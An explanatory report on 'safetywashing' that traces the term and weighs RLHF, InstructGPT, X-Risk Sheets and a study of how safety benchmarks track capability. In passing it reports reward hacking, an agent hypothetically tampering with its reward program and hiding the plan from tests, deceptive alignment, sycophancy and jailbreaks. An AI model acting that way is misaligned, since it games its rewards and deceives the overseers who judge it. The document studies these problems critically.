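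Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a test of truthfulness, it gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

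The contractors' preferences also showed in InstructGPT's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected it did so because they had told the contractors to reward modesty about what one knows. They also warned that InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when it was harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size, so making a model better at following instructions could also make it easier to misuse.

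### Alignment research or product development?

OpenAI's alignment team developed InstructGPT and presented it as alignment research. The team also gave a business reason for the work. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, so the team concluded that spending on alignment was more cost-effective than building a larger model, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done.

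They saw no conflict between the two. Researchers call the performance a system loses when it is made safer an *alignment tax*, and developers who face one may prefer to leave the system unsafe. InstructGPT did get worse at some standard language tests, but the team removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the third step. They considered this good news for RLHF, because companies are more likely to adopt a safety technique with a low tax. The argument is sensible, but it makes safety-washing hard to detect, because the ideal safety technique on this view is one that a company would want to use anyway, and from outside, using it looks the same as product development.

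Ouyang and colleagues seem to have anticipated the comparison. They acknowledge in a footnote that companies often train models on human data, but say the usual aim is a model that performs well at one company's task, whereas theirs was to advance alignment in general. Readers can check the method and results, but they can't verify the stated aim.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", a 2022 OpenAI paper, is a poor target for a charge of deceit because it discloses its limits. It calls its models "neither fully aligned nor fully safe" and admits that its approach doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. It argues that working on real products shows researchers what works and what doesn't, and that several proposals for aligning superhuman AI use reinforcement learning from human feedback as a component. A critic can doubt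 these arguments. Larger claims are more likely to come from people who use the word "alignment" without the paper's qualifications. According to Wilfley and colleagues, the word appeared 4 times in the articles on OpenAI's website in 2021 and 57 times in 2022. The count shows how quickly OpenAI took up the term in public, but not whether any particular use was misleading.

### Differential progress

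Such research has to be judged by how much safety it adds beyond what more capable systems would have brought anyway. This added safety is called differential progress, and there are two ways to look for it.

One test is to compare systems of similar general ability. The hypothetical chatbot paper described at the beginning failed this test, because an ordinary model of the same ability gave just as few dangerous answers. InstructGPT does better. It started from the same GPT-3 as the model it was compared with, and it made up less information even though it scored slightly worse on several standard benchmarks. Added general ability doesn't seem to explain the gain in truthfulness. But if following instructions counts as a capability, as a customer would probably say, InstructGPT improved safety and capability together. Researchers have since tried to make this kind of comparison routine,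 for example with "X-Risk Sheets" that authors attach to their papers.

The other way is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the research. Suppose that dangerous AI is due in 120 months and an adequate way to align it in 130, leaving ten months of danger. A paper that brings alignment forward by five months and dangerous AI forward by two cuts the gap to seven. If the paper brings both forward by five months, the gap is still ten, even though chatbots now visibly behave better. People who worry about existential risk care most about this comparison, but nobody can observe the world without the paper, and estimates can differ enormously.

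### Christiano's defence of human feedback

Critics thought RLHF had mainly brought dangerous AI closer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on it between 2017 and 2020. He had not expected simple human feedback to be enough, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they had little interest in how it might later fail. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study its failures and develop better versions, for example by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

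Christiano did not think RLHF had sped up AI much. He thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also thought it was unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, because progress might then come more abruptly later. His "wild guess" was that all his work at OpenAI, including on early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

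*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the comments, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had caused the equivalent of $10 billion in extra investment in capabilities research, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it much easier for more people to use, and because people had not appreciated how good language models had become.

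The evidence they argued over was inconclusive. OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-3 that differed mainly in their use of a reward model, and Christiano said that comparisons found a real but modest improvement. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI might have changed other things between the versions, including the data. The critic's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was hostile to users after its release in February 2023. If Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, its failure would suggest that the method was commercially important, but the only evidence that Microsoft had done so was an informed guess by another LessWrong user.

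The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that figure. He estimated that the whole ChatGPT release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Both estimates were guesses, and neither measures the effect of RLHF alone. The critic also worried that large, less careful companies had joined the race, an effect the estimates in weeks don't capture.

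Another reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it happens sooner, and that one has to weigh a harmful effect against the benefits before calling the work harmful overall. His reasoning is sound, but it still depends on the estimates nobody can check.

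### Whether feedback hides problems

The critics' other main objection was that RLHF covers up problems without solving them. It trains a system to produce answers that people like, so the remaining faults are likely to be ones they don't notice. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a story of Christiano's about an OpenAI model rewarded for cheerful text. The model settled on wedding parties as the most cheerful subject and steered every prompt towards one. That fault was obvious, but a system that had learned to deceive its judges would be much harder to catch.

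Christiano accepted that some bad behaviour looks fine, but replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with a weak judge and have a better judge look for what the weak one missed. He also doubted that withholding RLHF would force companies to find deeper solutions, since they had plenty of other quick fixes.

In the same discussion, a commenter explained why a fix might not carry over to later systems. Alice trains an AI agent, and it learns to tamper with the program that gives it rewards. She adds a penalty for getting close to that program, and the tampering stops. Her colleague Bob points out that a more capable agent could explore its surroundings for innocent reasons and learn how everything works without triggering the penalty. It could then form a plan to tamper that Alice's test had given it no reason to reveal. Her experiment is sound and honestly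 reported, but it doesn't show that she has solved the problem for the systems she is worried about.

Christiano, the best-known defender of RLHF, had expected more ambitious methods, such as debate, to start working on much smaller models than they did. He conceded that he had been wrong by a factor of about a hundred, which meant that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. He also wrote that improving RLHF was not "automatically 'alignment'" and that people doing that work should explain which important failures it would help to prevent, which is close to what the critics wanted.

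### Alexander's "fossil fuel community"

Safety and capabilities research were hard to separate partly because the same people often did both. In August 2022, the year of Adam Scholl's LessWrong post on "safetywashing", Scott Alexander compared the situation to a world where oil companies and environmental activists all belonged to a "fossil fuel community". In his essay, carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Exxon and Shell would work on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety". They would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

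Alexander thought AI was like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which he called the two biggest capabilities companies. He said their defence would probably be that building AI and aligning it might go together, like building aeroplanes and preventing them from crashing. But many people in AI safety thought that nobody knew how to align a superintelligent AI and that the best chance was to delay it, so he found it odd that they were so friendly with the people building it. He described the case for behaving more like environmentalists, which might mean showing mild disapproval when a friend takes a job in capabilities research, or campaigning for regulation.

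He also gave reasons against this. One reason, according to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, was that safety campaigners would mostly slow down American labs and let less careful countries win. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, was more sympathetic to slowing down and thought the community had shown too little interest in it.

Alexander doesn't accuse anyone in the essay of misrepresenting their work, so his comparison is not a washing charge. It is relevant because Alexander, a prominent writer on AI risk, took his model directly from environmentalism rather than from the debate about AI ethics boards. The comparison also helps explain why a safety label could be so ambiguous. Greenpeace's staff generally don't work in oil drilling, so the public can tell from its name which side they are on, but a safety researcher at OpenAI might be improving the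 company's main product.

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* added that people who work on AI safety and people who work on capabilities also share a philosophy. Both groups hope for a technological utopia and regard AI as the most useful tool for building it. If so, a critic can learn little about a paper from its author's hopes for the future and has to look at what the research does.

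## How "safetywashing" got its name, 2022–2023

About a month before Alexander imagined his "fossil fuel community", Adam Scholl had also drawn on environmentalism, to coin a word. His LessWrong post *Safetywashing*, published on 1 July 2022, proposed that name for making oneself or one's project look better for AI alignment than it is. The post contains the earliest known written definition of the word. Ren and colleagues gave their paper the same title two years later.

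### Butterflies and hotel towels

Scholl begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. He writes that Chevron spends little on the preserve but many millions on television advertisements that present it as evidence of environmental stewardship. In a footnote, he traces this claim to *The Corporate Planet*, a book he found unfriendly to Chevron. He confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist and found the numbers plausible, but he says he wouldn't be shocked if the claim were misleading.

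An advertisement like this can mislead viewers without containing a false statement. Someone who sees an expensive campaign about butterflies may assume that Chevron's commitment to the environment is as large as the campaign.

His other example is the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels, the kind of sign in the usual story about the origin of "greenwashing". Scholl guesses that these signs do slightly more good than harm and that some hoteliers earnestly care. But he suspects that hotels would care less about water if utilities were cheaper, and that Chevron would care less about butterflies if environmental regulations cost it less. His idea of greenwashing is looser than Delmas and Burbano's, which requires poor environmental performance. For Scholl, a practice can be greenwashing even if it helps a little and the person behind it is sincere, though he says the most central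 cases involve deception.

The field of alignment was attracting more money, attention and people every year, and Scholl expected this growth to give people more reason to portray themselves or their projects as "more alignment-friendly than they are". Once many funders and job candidates care about alignment, a start-up can benefit from using the word without changing its plans. This is the version of the washing charge that rests on incentives. Supporting it requires evidence of a pattern across many projects, but Scholl gives only one example from AI.

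Valentine, a commenter, connected the prediction with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. If funders look for the word "alignment" to find useful work, applicants will learn to use it. Another user, trevor, later called the phenomenon "real, inevitable, and profoundly unsurprising" but thought the post did nothing to prepare readers for how complicated it would be, with wishful thinkers and adversaries alike adapting to whatever readers came to expect of them.

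### The "safest path to general intelligence"

Scholl's AI example is a company that had recently launched to train transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, to use every API in the world. An API is an interface that lets one program operate another. The company called its plan the "safest path to general intelligence".

Scholl does not name the company, but it was almost certainly Adept, a start-up that launched in late April 2022. New Savanna's *I called it. Adept intends to make it so* (2022), a blog post from that week, quotes Adept's announcement, including the phrase about the safest path. Adept wanted to build an assistant that would work inside existing software and respond to requests such as producing a monthly compliance report or drawing stairs between two points in a blueprint.

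As Scholl understood Adept's argument, the project would help with alignment because it involved collecting feedback about people's preferences. People also often wish AI systems could act in the physical world more easily, which a system that can use all the APIs can do. Adept's announcement does make the point about feedback, but it also gives a reason that Scholl leaves out. In the passage that New Savanna reproduces, Adept says its models are much narrower than giant models that generate language or make decisions on their own. It says that problems with bias are easier to reduce because its models are just an interface to existing tools.

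Part of what Adept meant by "safest" was therefore about bias, so Scholl may have judged the company by a meaning of safety that it only partly intended. This is only a partial defence, because Adept was describing a route to general intelligence, where the bigger dangers would matter most. Adept's claim to be narrow is also hard to reconcile with its ambitions. In a company press release, its chief executive, David Luan, said that true general intelligence requires transformers "that can act – not just read and write". A badly aligned system that can operate every program on a computer could do more damage than one that only writes text.

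Scholl's question about the hotels applies here too. Would Adept have collected feedback from its users if nobody had cared about alignment? It surely would have, because feedback makes the product better. Collecting it is therefore poor evidence that Adept cared about safety, but the feedback could still help with alignment. OpenAI's alignment team had made much the same argument for InstructGPT that March, with experiments to support it.

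Scholl admits in a footnote that he had not talked with anyone at Adept and knew only what its website said. He guessed that the project hurt the chances of keeping general AI safe more than it helped, but said he might be missing something. Adept had made a public claim and clearly stood to benefit from it, but Scholl could only guess how far the claim was from the truth. To establish that, he would have had to show that Adept's approach was more dangerous than the alternatives, which probably nobody could have done in 2022.

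One reader, jimrandomh, found it hard to imagine the example fooling a smart person, and thought greenwashing works on people who are inattentive, not very smart or rewarded for believing it. But jimrandomh thought safetywashing could still hinder anyone who wanted politicians or the public to pressure AI companies, and could help some researchers live with doubts about their own work. A company might also talk about safety just to show that it belongs to the right group. In that case, it hardly matters how absurd the claim is unless there is a backlash, and few people have time to criticise the strategies of minor AI companies.

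The remark about politicians is close to what Metzinger meant by ethics washing, where industry uses ethical debate to hold off regulation. But jimrandomh arrived at the idea from greenwashing and didn't mention ethics washing.

Scholl doesn't mention it either. He gives greenwashing as his model and says nothing about AI ethics boards, Google's advisory council or the European guidelines. In the comments he stayed with environmental examples. One was a DuPont advertisement in which sea mammals dance to Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" because the company is introducing double-hulled oil tankers. He suggested, half in jest, testing people who profess concern about alignment by asking whether they hope for the same reaction. Another commenter thought "safewashing" would be a closer parallel to "greenwashing", but conceded that people say "AI safety" more often than "safe AI".

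Scholl could explain and justify the new word "safetywashing" without referring to ethics washing. He may still have heard of the older term, which had been in use for four years and appears in Brundage and colleagues' 2020 report.

### A recollection from 2018

In a comment on Scholl's post, the LessWrong user jacquesthibs wrote that they had heard the term "safety-washing" a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018, and that it had seemed "pretty well-known" then, at least among the people they talked to. If this is right, the term is about four years older than Scholl's post and was used in AI ethics when people in that field were just starting to say "ethics washing".

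Scholl replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google for the word before writing and "didn't see much", though he might have missed something. He called the term "a fairly natural riff" and noted that someone had written a similar post on the Effective Altruism Forum a few months after his. The other user thought most of the 2018 conversations had been on Twitter, and maybe on Slack.

The exchange took place years after the events it concerns, following a comment that another user, habryka, wrote for LessWrong's review of posts from 2022. The results of that review are dated 2 February 2024 in the links collected under Scholl's post. Scholl's reply is very probably a comment under *Safetywashing* from 14 January 2024, which appears among the incoming links to *Beware safety-washing*, the similar post that Scholl mentioned. If so, the recollection was written by that day, probably five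 or six years after the conversations it describes.

The commenter's account is worth taking seriously because the commenter was working in the field at the time and had no obvious stake in the answer. The earliest known use of "ethics washing" was also spoken, in Marsden's talk. Search engines would not find conversations on a private Slack.

Most tweets are public, so a term that was well known on Twitter should have left some trace, even allowing for deleted accounts and poor search tools. No dated use of "safety-washing" for AI from before July 2022 has come to light.

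The commenter may also have mixed up two similar terms. People who worked on AI ethics in those years heard "ethics washing" constantly. VentureBeat's *How AI companies can avoid ethics washing* (2019) called it one of the essential phrases for understanding AI that year, also known as "ethics theater". By the time of the recollection, "safety washing" was common too, and had spread beyond the forums to pieces such as AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the comment that prompted the exchange, habryka said he had used Scholl's word at least every week or two for the past year but didn't know whether it had come from Scholl's post. Since he used the word so often and still couldn't say where he had picked it up within the last eighteen months, a memory from 2018 needs some support.

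In the closest thing to an earlier use found so far, a researcher raised the charge but doubted that it fit. In 2019 OpenAI had released Safety Gym, a set of tools for testing whether a learning system respects safety constraints while it learns. About two years later, VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools* asked whether such tools make AI any safer. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, answered that Safety Gym "doesn't feel like 'ethics washing' so much as maybe wishful thinking". He gave the example of a self-driving car that is told to avoid collisions but could obey and still drive two centimetres away from other cars at all times. Its designers could add more rules, but they wouldn't know in advance what solution the system would find.

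Cook was discussing a safety-branded lab's safety tool, which might not deliver safety. "Safety-washing" would have fitted perfectly, but he used the older term and then decided that it was too harsh. One researcher's choice of words is weak evidence, but it is a little surprising if "safety-washing" had been well known since 2018.

The recollection could be accurate, but it is uncorroborated and doesn't show what people meant by the word in 2018. They might have been talking about self-driving cars. An earlier use also wouldn't show that Scholl took the word from AI ethics, since he looked for precedents and found hardly any.

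### Sincere people and a narrower word

Scholl's readers quickly applied his term to people who were not trying to mislead anyone. MathiasKB argued that greenwashing and safetywashing also give people who earnestly care "a false impression that they are meaningfully contributing". For example, bans on plastic straws let people feel they are helping the climate while the main causes of warming continue.

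The commenter, MathiasKB, gave the personal example of leaving a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament, with only a strained idea of how this would lead to safer AI. Looking back, MathiasKB thought the real aim had been to do something that *looked* like a contribution. Most people MathiasKB met in AI policy seemed to be making similar mistakes. They justified their work by its indirect benefits, such as better norms or a more influential position later. MathiasKB accepted that such benefits are real, but was very sceptical of work without promising direct effects.

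This resembles the "means/ends decoupling" that Lyon and Montgomery describe. It is incomplete as a charge of washing, because the person misled is mostly the one doing the work. It is still among the most credible comments in the discussion, since MathiasKB was giving evidence against their own career.

TW123, who worked for the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, thought people were already too suspicious of indirect benefits. Straws are a tiny part of the climate problem, which is easy to calculate, but policy could make a very large difference to AI because a more cooperative world would develop it more prudently. TW123's example of a large indirect effect was a billionaire who had started a cryptocurrency exchange and was paying for some AI safety research. This was evidently Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so the example now also shows that large indirect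 effects can be unreliable.

Scholl shared MathiasKB's worry, and thought it was surprisingly easy in this field to make things worse by accident. He had the impression that people often take jobs in capabilities research believing the work will somehow help safety, just because an organisation's leaders "pay lip service" to the subject, even when the organisation gives safety a small share of its attention and actively tries to advance the state of the art. Hoffman had said something similar about OpenAI in 2017. Scholl's post had illustrated the problem with a start-up's launch announcement, but this description would cover a large lab with a real safety team.

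Other readers suggested remedies. The top-scoring comment recommended X-Risk Sheets, the questionnaires for research-paper authors. Andrew Critch, who had used the term "existential safety" in his 2020 report with Krueger, wrote that people needed to say it, or "x-safety", more often. He added that "long-term risk" no longer worked as a synonym for existential risk, presumably because the danger no longer seemed so distant. TW123 agreed, and thought "existential safety" was also a better term than "alignment", which can improve without clearly reducing existential risk. Scholl's definition has the same weakness because it uses the phrase "alignment-friendly".

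### *Beware safety-washing*

On 13 January 2023 Lizka Vaintrob posted *Beware safety-washing* on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Scholl had written mostly about how a growing field changes people's incentives, while Vaintrob focused more on what a company might do and how others should respond.

She lists four tactics a company might use: choosing whichever approach to safety is most convenient, using the word "safety" for things like unbiased or inoffensive AI, publicising a safety team that has little power, and promoting the idea that concerns about AI safety are crazy. The use of a weak safety team is the easiest to check, because former members can describe what happened when they objected to something. Choosing a convenient approach is much harder to prove, since that approach may also be the best one. The last tactic is not really washing, because a company that ridicules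 safety concerns isn't claiming any virtue, but the ridicule might make a weak safety programme look adequate by lowering public expectations.

Vaintrob compares safetywashing to greenwashing and "humanewashing", the misleading use of farm scenes and phrases such as "humanely raised" to sell animal products. She quotes a Vox article about a food marketing firm's survey, in which claims about welfare and naturalness made over half of consumers more inclined to buy. The comparison supports what she calls "thwarted incentive". A company that can win approval with a label has less reason to do the expensive work the label implies. By the same logic, a competitor that does the work gets no credit for it.

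*Beware safety-washing* suggests, as one remedy, an outside standard like the Certified Humane label for animal products, although Vaintrob warns that companies might game it. A commenter who had written a report on the Fair Trade movement said that the involvement of major companies seemed to have weakened its existing standards and led to many weaker certification schemes. The commenter took this as weak evidence for limiting how much say AI labs get in safety decisions, but thought that shutting them out would be counterproductive.

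In a footnote, Vaintrob says she noticed Scholl's "very similar" post only after writing a draft. She does not say whether the draft already used the word "safetywashing". If it did, she and Scholl probably coined it independently from "greenwashing" within about six months of each other, which is what Scholl had in mind when he called the word a natural riff. She could also have heard it from someone who had read his post.

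The other footnote explicitly mentions ethics washing. Vaintrob writes that safety is not the only ethical concern about AI, and probably not the most popular one, and she links to a Forbes article on "AI Ethics washing" for the others. She says she only skimmed the article. By her summary, it sorts companies that engage in ethics washing into four groups, from those who do it out of ignorance to those who brazenly lie, and seems to use self-driving cars as its main example. It also explains related terms, including "ethics shopping" and "ethics bashing".

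Vaintrob doesn't name Wagner, who had written about the first of these terms in 2018, or Bietti, who had written about the second in 2020. She apparently learned the academic vocabulary from a magazine. She also treats ethics washing as a parallel problem that concerns other issues, not as the source of her idea. A commenter called safety-washing "a special case of ethics washing" and added that great minds think alike, which people usually say when two thinkers have reached the same idea separately. By January 2023, people in the existential-risk community had written that the two charges were related, but neither Vaintrob nor the commenter said that one had grown out of the other.

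On LessWrong, a reader of *Beware safety-washing* suggested that anyone who could stop companies from merely pretending to meet their customers' concerns could probably also solve "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system only pretends to share its makers' goals.

### Who may say "safety"

The most serious objection to Vaintrob's post concerned her example of companies that say "safety" when they mean unbiased AI. A commenter replied that anyone who wants AI to be harmless in the future should want it to be harmless now, so work on bias is relevant to safety.

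Vaintrob responded by separating three motives for making a system less sexist. Some developers want to learn how to control what their systems say, as practice for preventing a catastrophe. Others think reducing sexism is important in itself, which she considered very good but a different goal. A third group finds the deeper safety problem too hard, works on sexism instead because they know how to make progress on it, and calls that "safety". She thought only this last group was likely to cause confusion and harm.

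The commenter then described the researcher from the start of this report, who doubts existential risk and works on nearer dangers. The commenter shared this view and said that a significant number of others did too, "some perhaps secretly". Such a researcher fits none of Vaintrob's three groups, because they work on safety, mean what they say and have not given up on a harder problem, which they don't believe is urgent.

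The objection shows that this researcher is not safety-washing merely by using the word. Most people would say that a system that misdiagnoses fewer patients is safer, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already used "safety" for ordinary accidents in 2016. But whether the word misleads also depends on the audience. If the researcher tells a hospital that the work improves AI safety, the hospital will understand. If the researcher says the same thing to a donor who wants to prevent human extinction, knowing that the donor will misunderstand, the claim is misleading even though it is true.

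Companies can misuse the term "existential safety" too, though using it for the narrower goal might protect the honest researcher. Another commenter on *Beware safety-washing* already thought that Google and DeepMind, and OpenAI and Microsoft, had done something "much worse than safety washing". The commenter said these companies' existential safety teams had "far too placated" people worried about the risk, called this "existential safety washing", and wanted a moratorium on developing AGI.

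## Measuring whether safety work is more than capability work, 2022–2026

The argument over who may say "safety" was partly about words, but researchers can also try to measure whether a method adds to safety or only to general ability. Dan Hendrycks took part in two such attempts. The first, published in June 2022, was a questionnaire for researchers writing safety papers. The second, in 2024, was a statistical study of *benchmarks*, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems.

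### X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced the questionnaire in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a few weeks before Scholl defined "safetywashing". They worried that safety research adds general ability as a side effect, which they called "capabilities externalities". For example, a researcher could raise a model's score on a truthfulness test by training it to be honest about what it doesn't know, or by giving it more knowledge, which also makes it more capable. They therefore wanted authors to demonstrate differential progress by measuring a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety.

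They also replied to people who, like Dewey, thought safety researchers need capable systems to study. They wrote that plenty of other people are already advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. This works as long as those people share their systems.

An X-Risk Sheet has fifteen questions, some with written answers and some with a box to tick. In paraphrase, they include:

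- In what way does the work add more to safety than to general ability?
- How might it speed up general ability or bring existential risks closer?
- Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions?
- Among people, do intelligence and education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Would the method cost a lot in general ability or economic value?

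A method that makes models more useful does badly on the third question, and one that makes them much less useful does badly on the last, because companies would probably not adopt it unless the law required it. The ideal method leaves general ability roughly unchanged. OpenAI's InstructGPT would do badly on the third question on at least two counts.

Hendrycks and Mazeika completed sheets for five papers, some of them their own. One sheet covered Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which the researchers had labelled actions as morally good or bad to test whether an AI player behaved decently. They described a future AI that controls a safety-critical system and causes harm on a massive scale because it does not know basic human values. They argued that the games add little to general ability because they overlap with an existing collection. They acknowledged, in answer to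 a question about how the work might speed up capabilities, that they had modified a popular software library to make GPT-2 run faster. They left the related boxes empty because other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

The admission about the software is useful, because few readers would have thought to ask. The connection to existential risk is weaker. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the games offer few opportunities to seek power, but reply that teaching AI basic human values is a necessary first step. That may be true, but someone could say the same about much research, and the form doesn't help readers distinguish first steps that lead to further progress from those that don't.

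### The dispute over the forms

Commenters on Scholl's post disagreed about whether X-Risk Sheets would reduce safetywashing. One compared the forms to the questionnaires that psychology students complete before running a study. In this commenter's experience, most students did what they wanted to do anyway and bent their answers to fit just before the deadline.

The commenter's example was a new paper on using AI to forecast world events, whose sheet included the argument that better forecasts could help political leaders in a turbulent world. The commenter had worked full time for about two years on a platform for forecasting AI, and had stopped after concluding that it didn't really matter for alignment. The commenter thought researchers could tell a similar story about most AI papers, whether or not the papers helped. The commenter also expected that if the sheets became common, researchers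 with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim something, which would increase safetywashing.

Someone who worked for Hendrycks agreed that people would exploit the forms but thought they could exploit vague talk and personal influence much more easily. A completed form gives critics a fixed argument to attack. Without one, funders would still hear that the forecasting paper was relevant to safety, and each audience might hear something different. The employee would have been a bit worried if every conference had required the forms, but saw less danger in requesting them only from people who wanted AI safety funding or already claimed to work on safety.

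The exchange partly supports the employee, since the critic could attack the forecasting claim only because its authors had written it down. But the employee also conceded that the sheets would be useless if funders only checked that the boxes were ticked. The sheets depend on authors to judge their own work and on readers to be sceptical.

### Turning benchmark results into one score

The 2024 study relied much less on authors' opinions. Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, asked whether safety benchmark scores go up anyway as models become more capable.

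They tested 26 chat models and 27 base models. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model has had further training to answer people. All were models that anyone could download, such as Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen 1.5, and they ranged from half a billion parameters to 180 billion. To measure general ability, Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks that covered common sense, logic, medical questions, school mathematics and general knowledge. They then proceeded in three steps:

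1. They put the results in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This stops a benchmark from counting for more just because its scores are more spread out.
2. They applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. The weights form a list called *PC*₁, and the capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ, the weighted sum of its rescaled results.
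3. They ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the *Spearman correlation* between the safety scores and the capabilities scores. This compares only the order of the models. It is 100% if the two orders match, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

The single score captured about 71% of the variation in results on the twelve benchmarks for the chat models and 78% for the base models. The best chat model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model scored −7.56. These scores are only relative to the other models.

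Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety scores with the computation used in training, which they often had to estimate by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of *tokens*, or pieces of text, in the training data. The results were mostly similar.

Five invented models and two capability tests are enough to show the calculation. All figures except the capabilities scores are percentages. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. The weapons score is 100 minus the percentage of correct answers to questions about making weapons.

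| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthful answers | Jailbreaks resisted | Weapons score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | −1.5 | 35 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 40 | 30 | −0.5 | 45 | 40 | 68 |
| C | 50 | 10 | −1.0 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 62 | 80 | 45 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 2.0 | 70 | 60 | 35 |

The knowledge test has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 14.1, so model A's score of 30 rescales to (30 − 50) / 14.1, or −1.41. Its maths score rescales to −0.71. Principal component analysis gives two positively correlated tests the same weight, 0.71, so A's capabilities score is 0.71 × (−1.41 − 0.71), or about −1.5.

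From least to most capable, the models are A, C, B, D and E. Their order on truthful answers is A, B, C, D and E, so only B and C swap places. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. With five models and Σ*d*² = 2, the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. The same calculation gives 10% for jailbreaks and −90% for weapons.

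A company that replaced model A with model E could accurately say it had doubled the share of truthful answers, even if it had done no safety work. E resists fewer jailbreaks than A, so the company could not claim a similar improvement there.

### The results of 2024

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. They treated anything below 40% as a low correlation. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. These are some of their figures for chat models:

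| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
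| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists jailbreaks that people have written | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids unethical choices in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

More capable chat models were better at recognising what is right, as tested by ETHICS, but they were also more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may measure ability while tests of behaviour may not, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark.

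The MT-Bench figure supports critics of human-feedback training, who had said that making a chatbot please people is much the same as making it more capable. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62.1%.

Small differences in how researchers measure a property could matter a great deal. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, while another measure, root mean squared calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation.

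Suppose one model is always 60% confident on yes-or-no questions and gets 60% of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A second model is always 95% confident and gets 90% right, so it is slightly overconfident. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, and lower is better. The first model gets 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, while the second gets 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.09. The second model scores much better even though it is worse calibrated. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model.

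### Association, public relations and grants

Ren and colleagues describe three ways in which safetywashing comes about. The first is association, where people tend to count a paper as safety research because it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher, even when the same paper would look like ordinary capabilities work with different authors. The second is public relations, where companies try to look responsible by reporting safety scores that rise with capability, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. The third is grant applications, where researchers present work that mainly advances capabilities as safety research because funders want to pay for safety.

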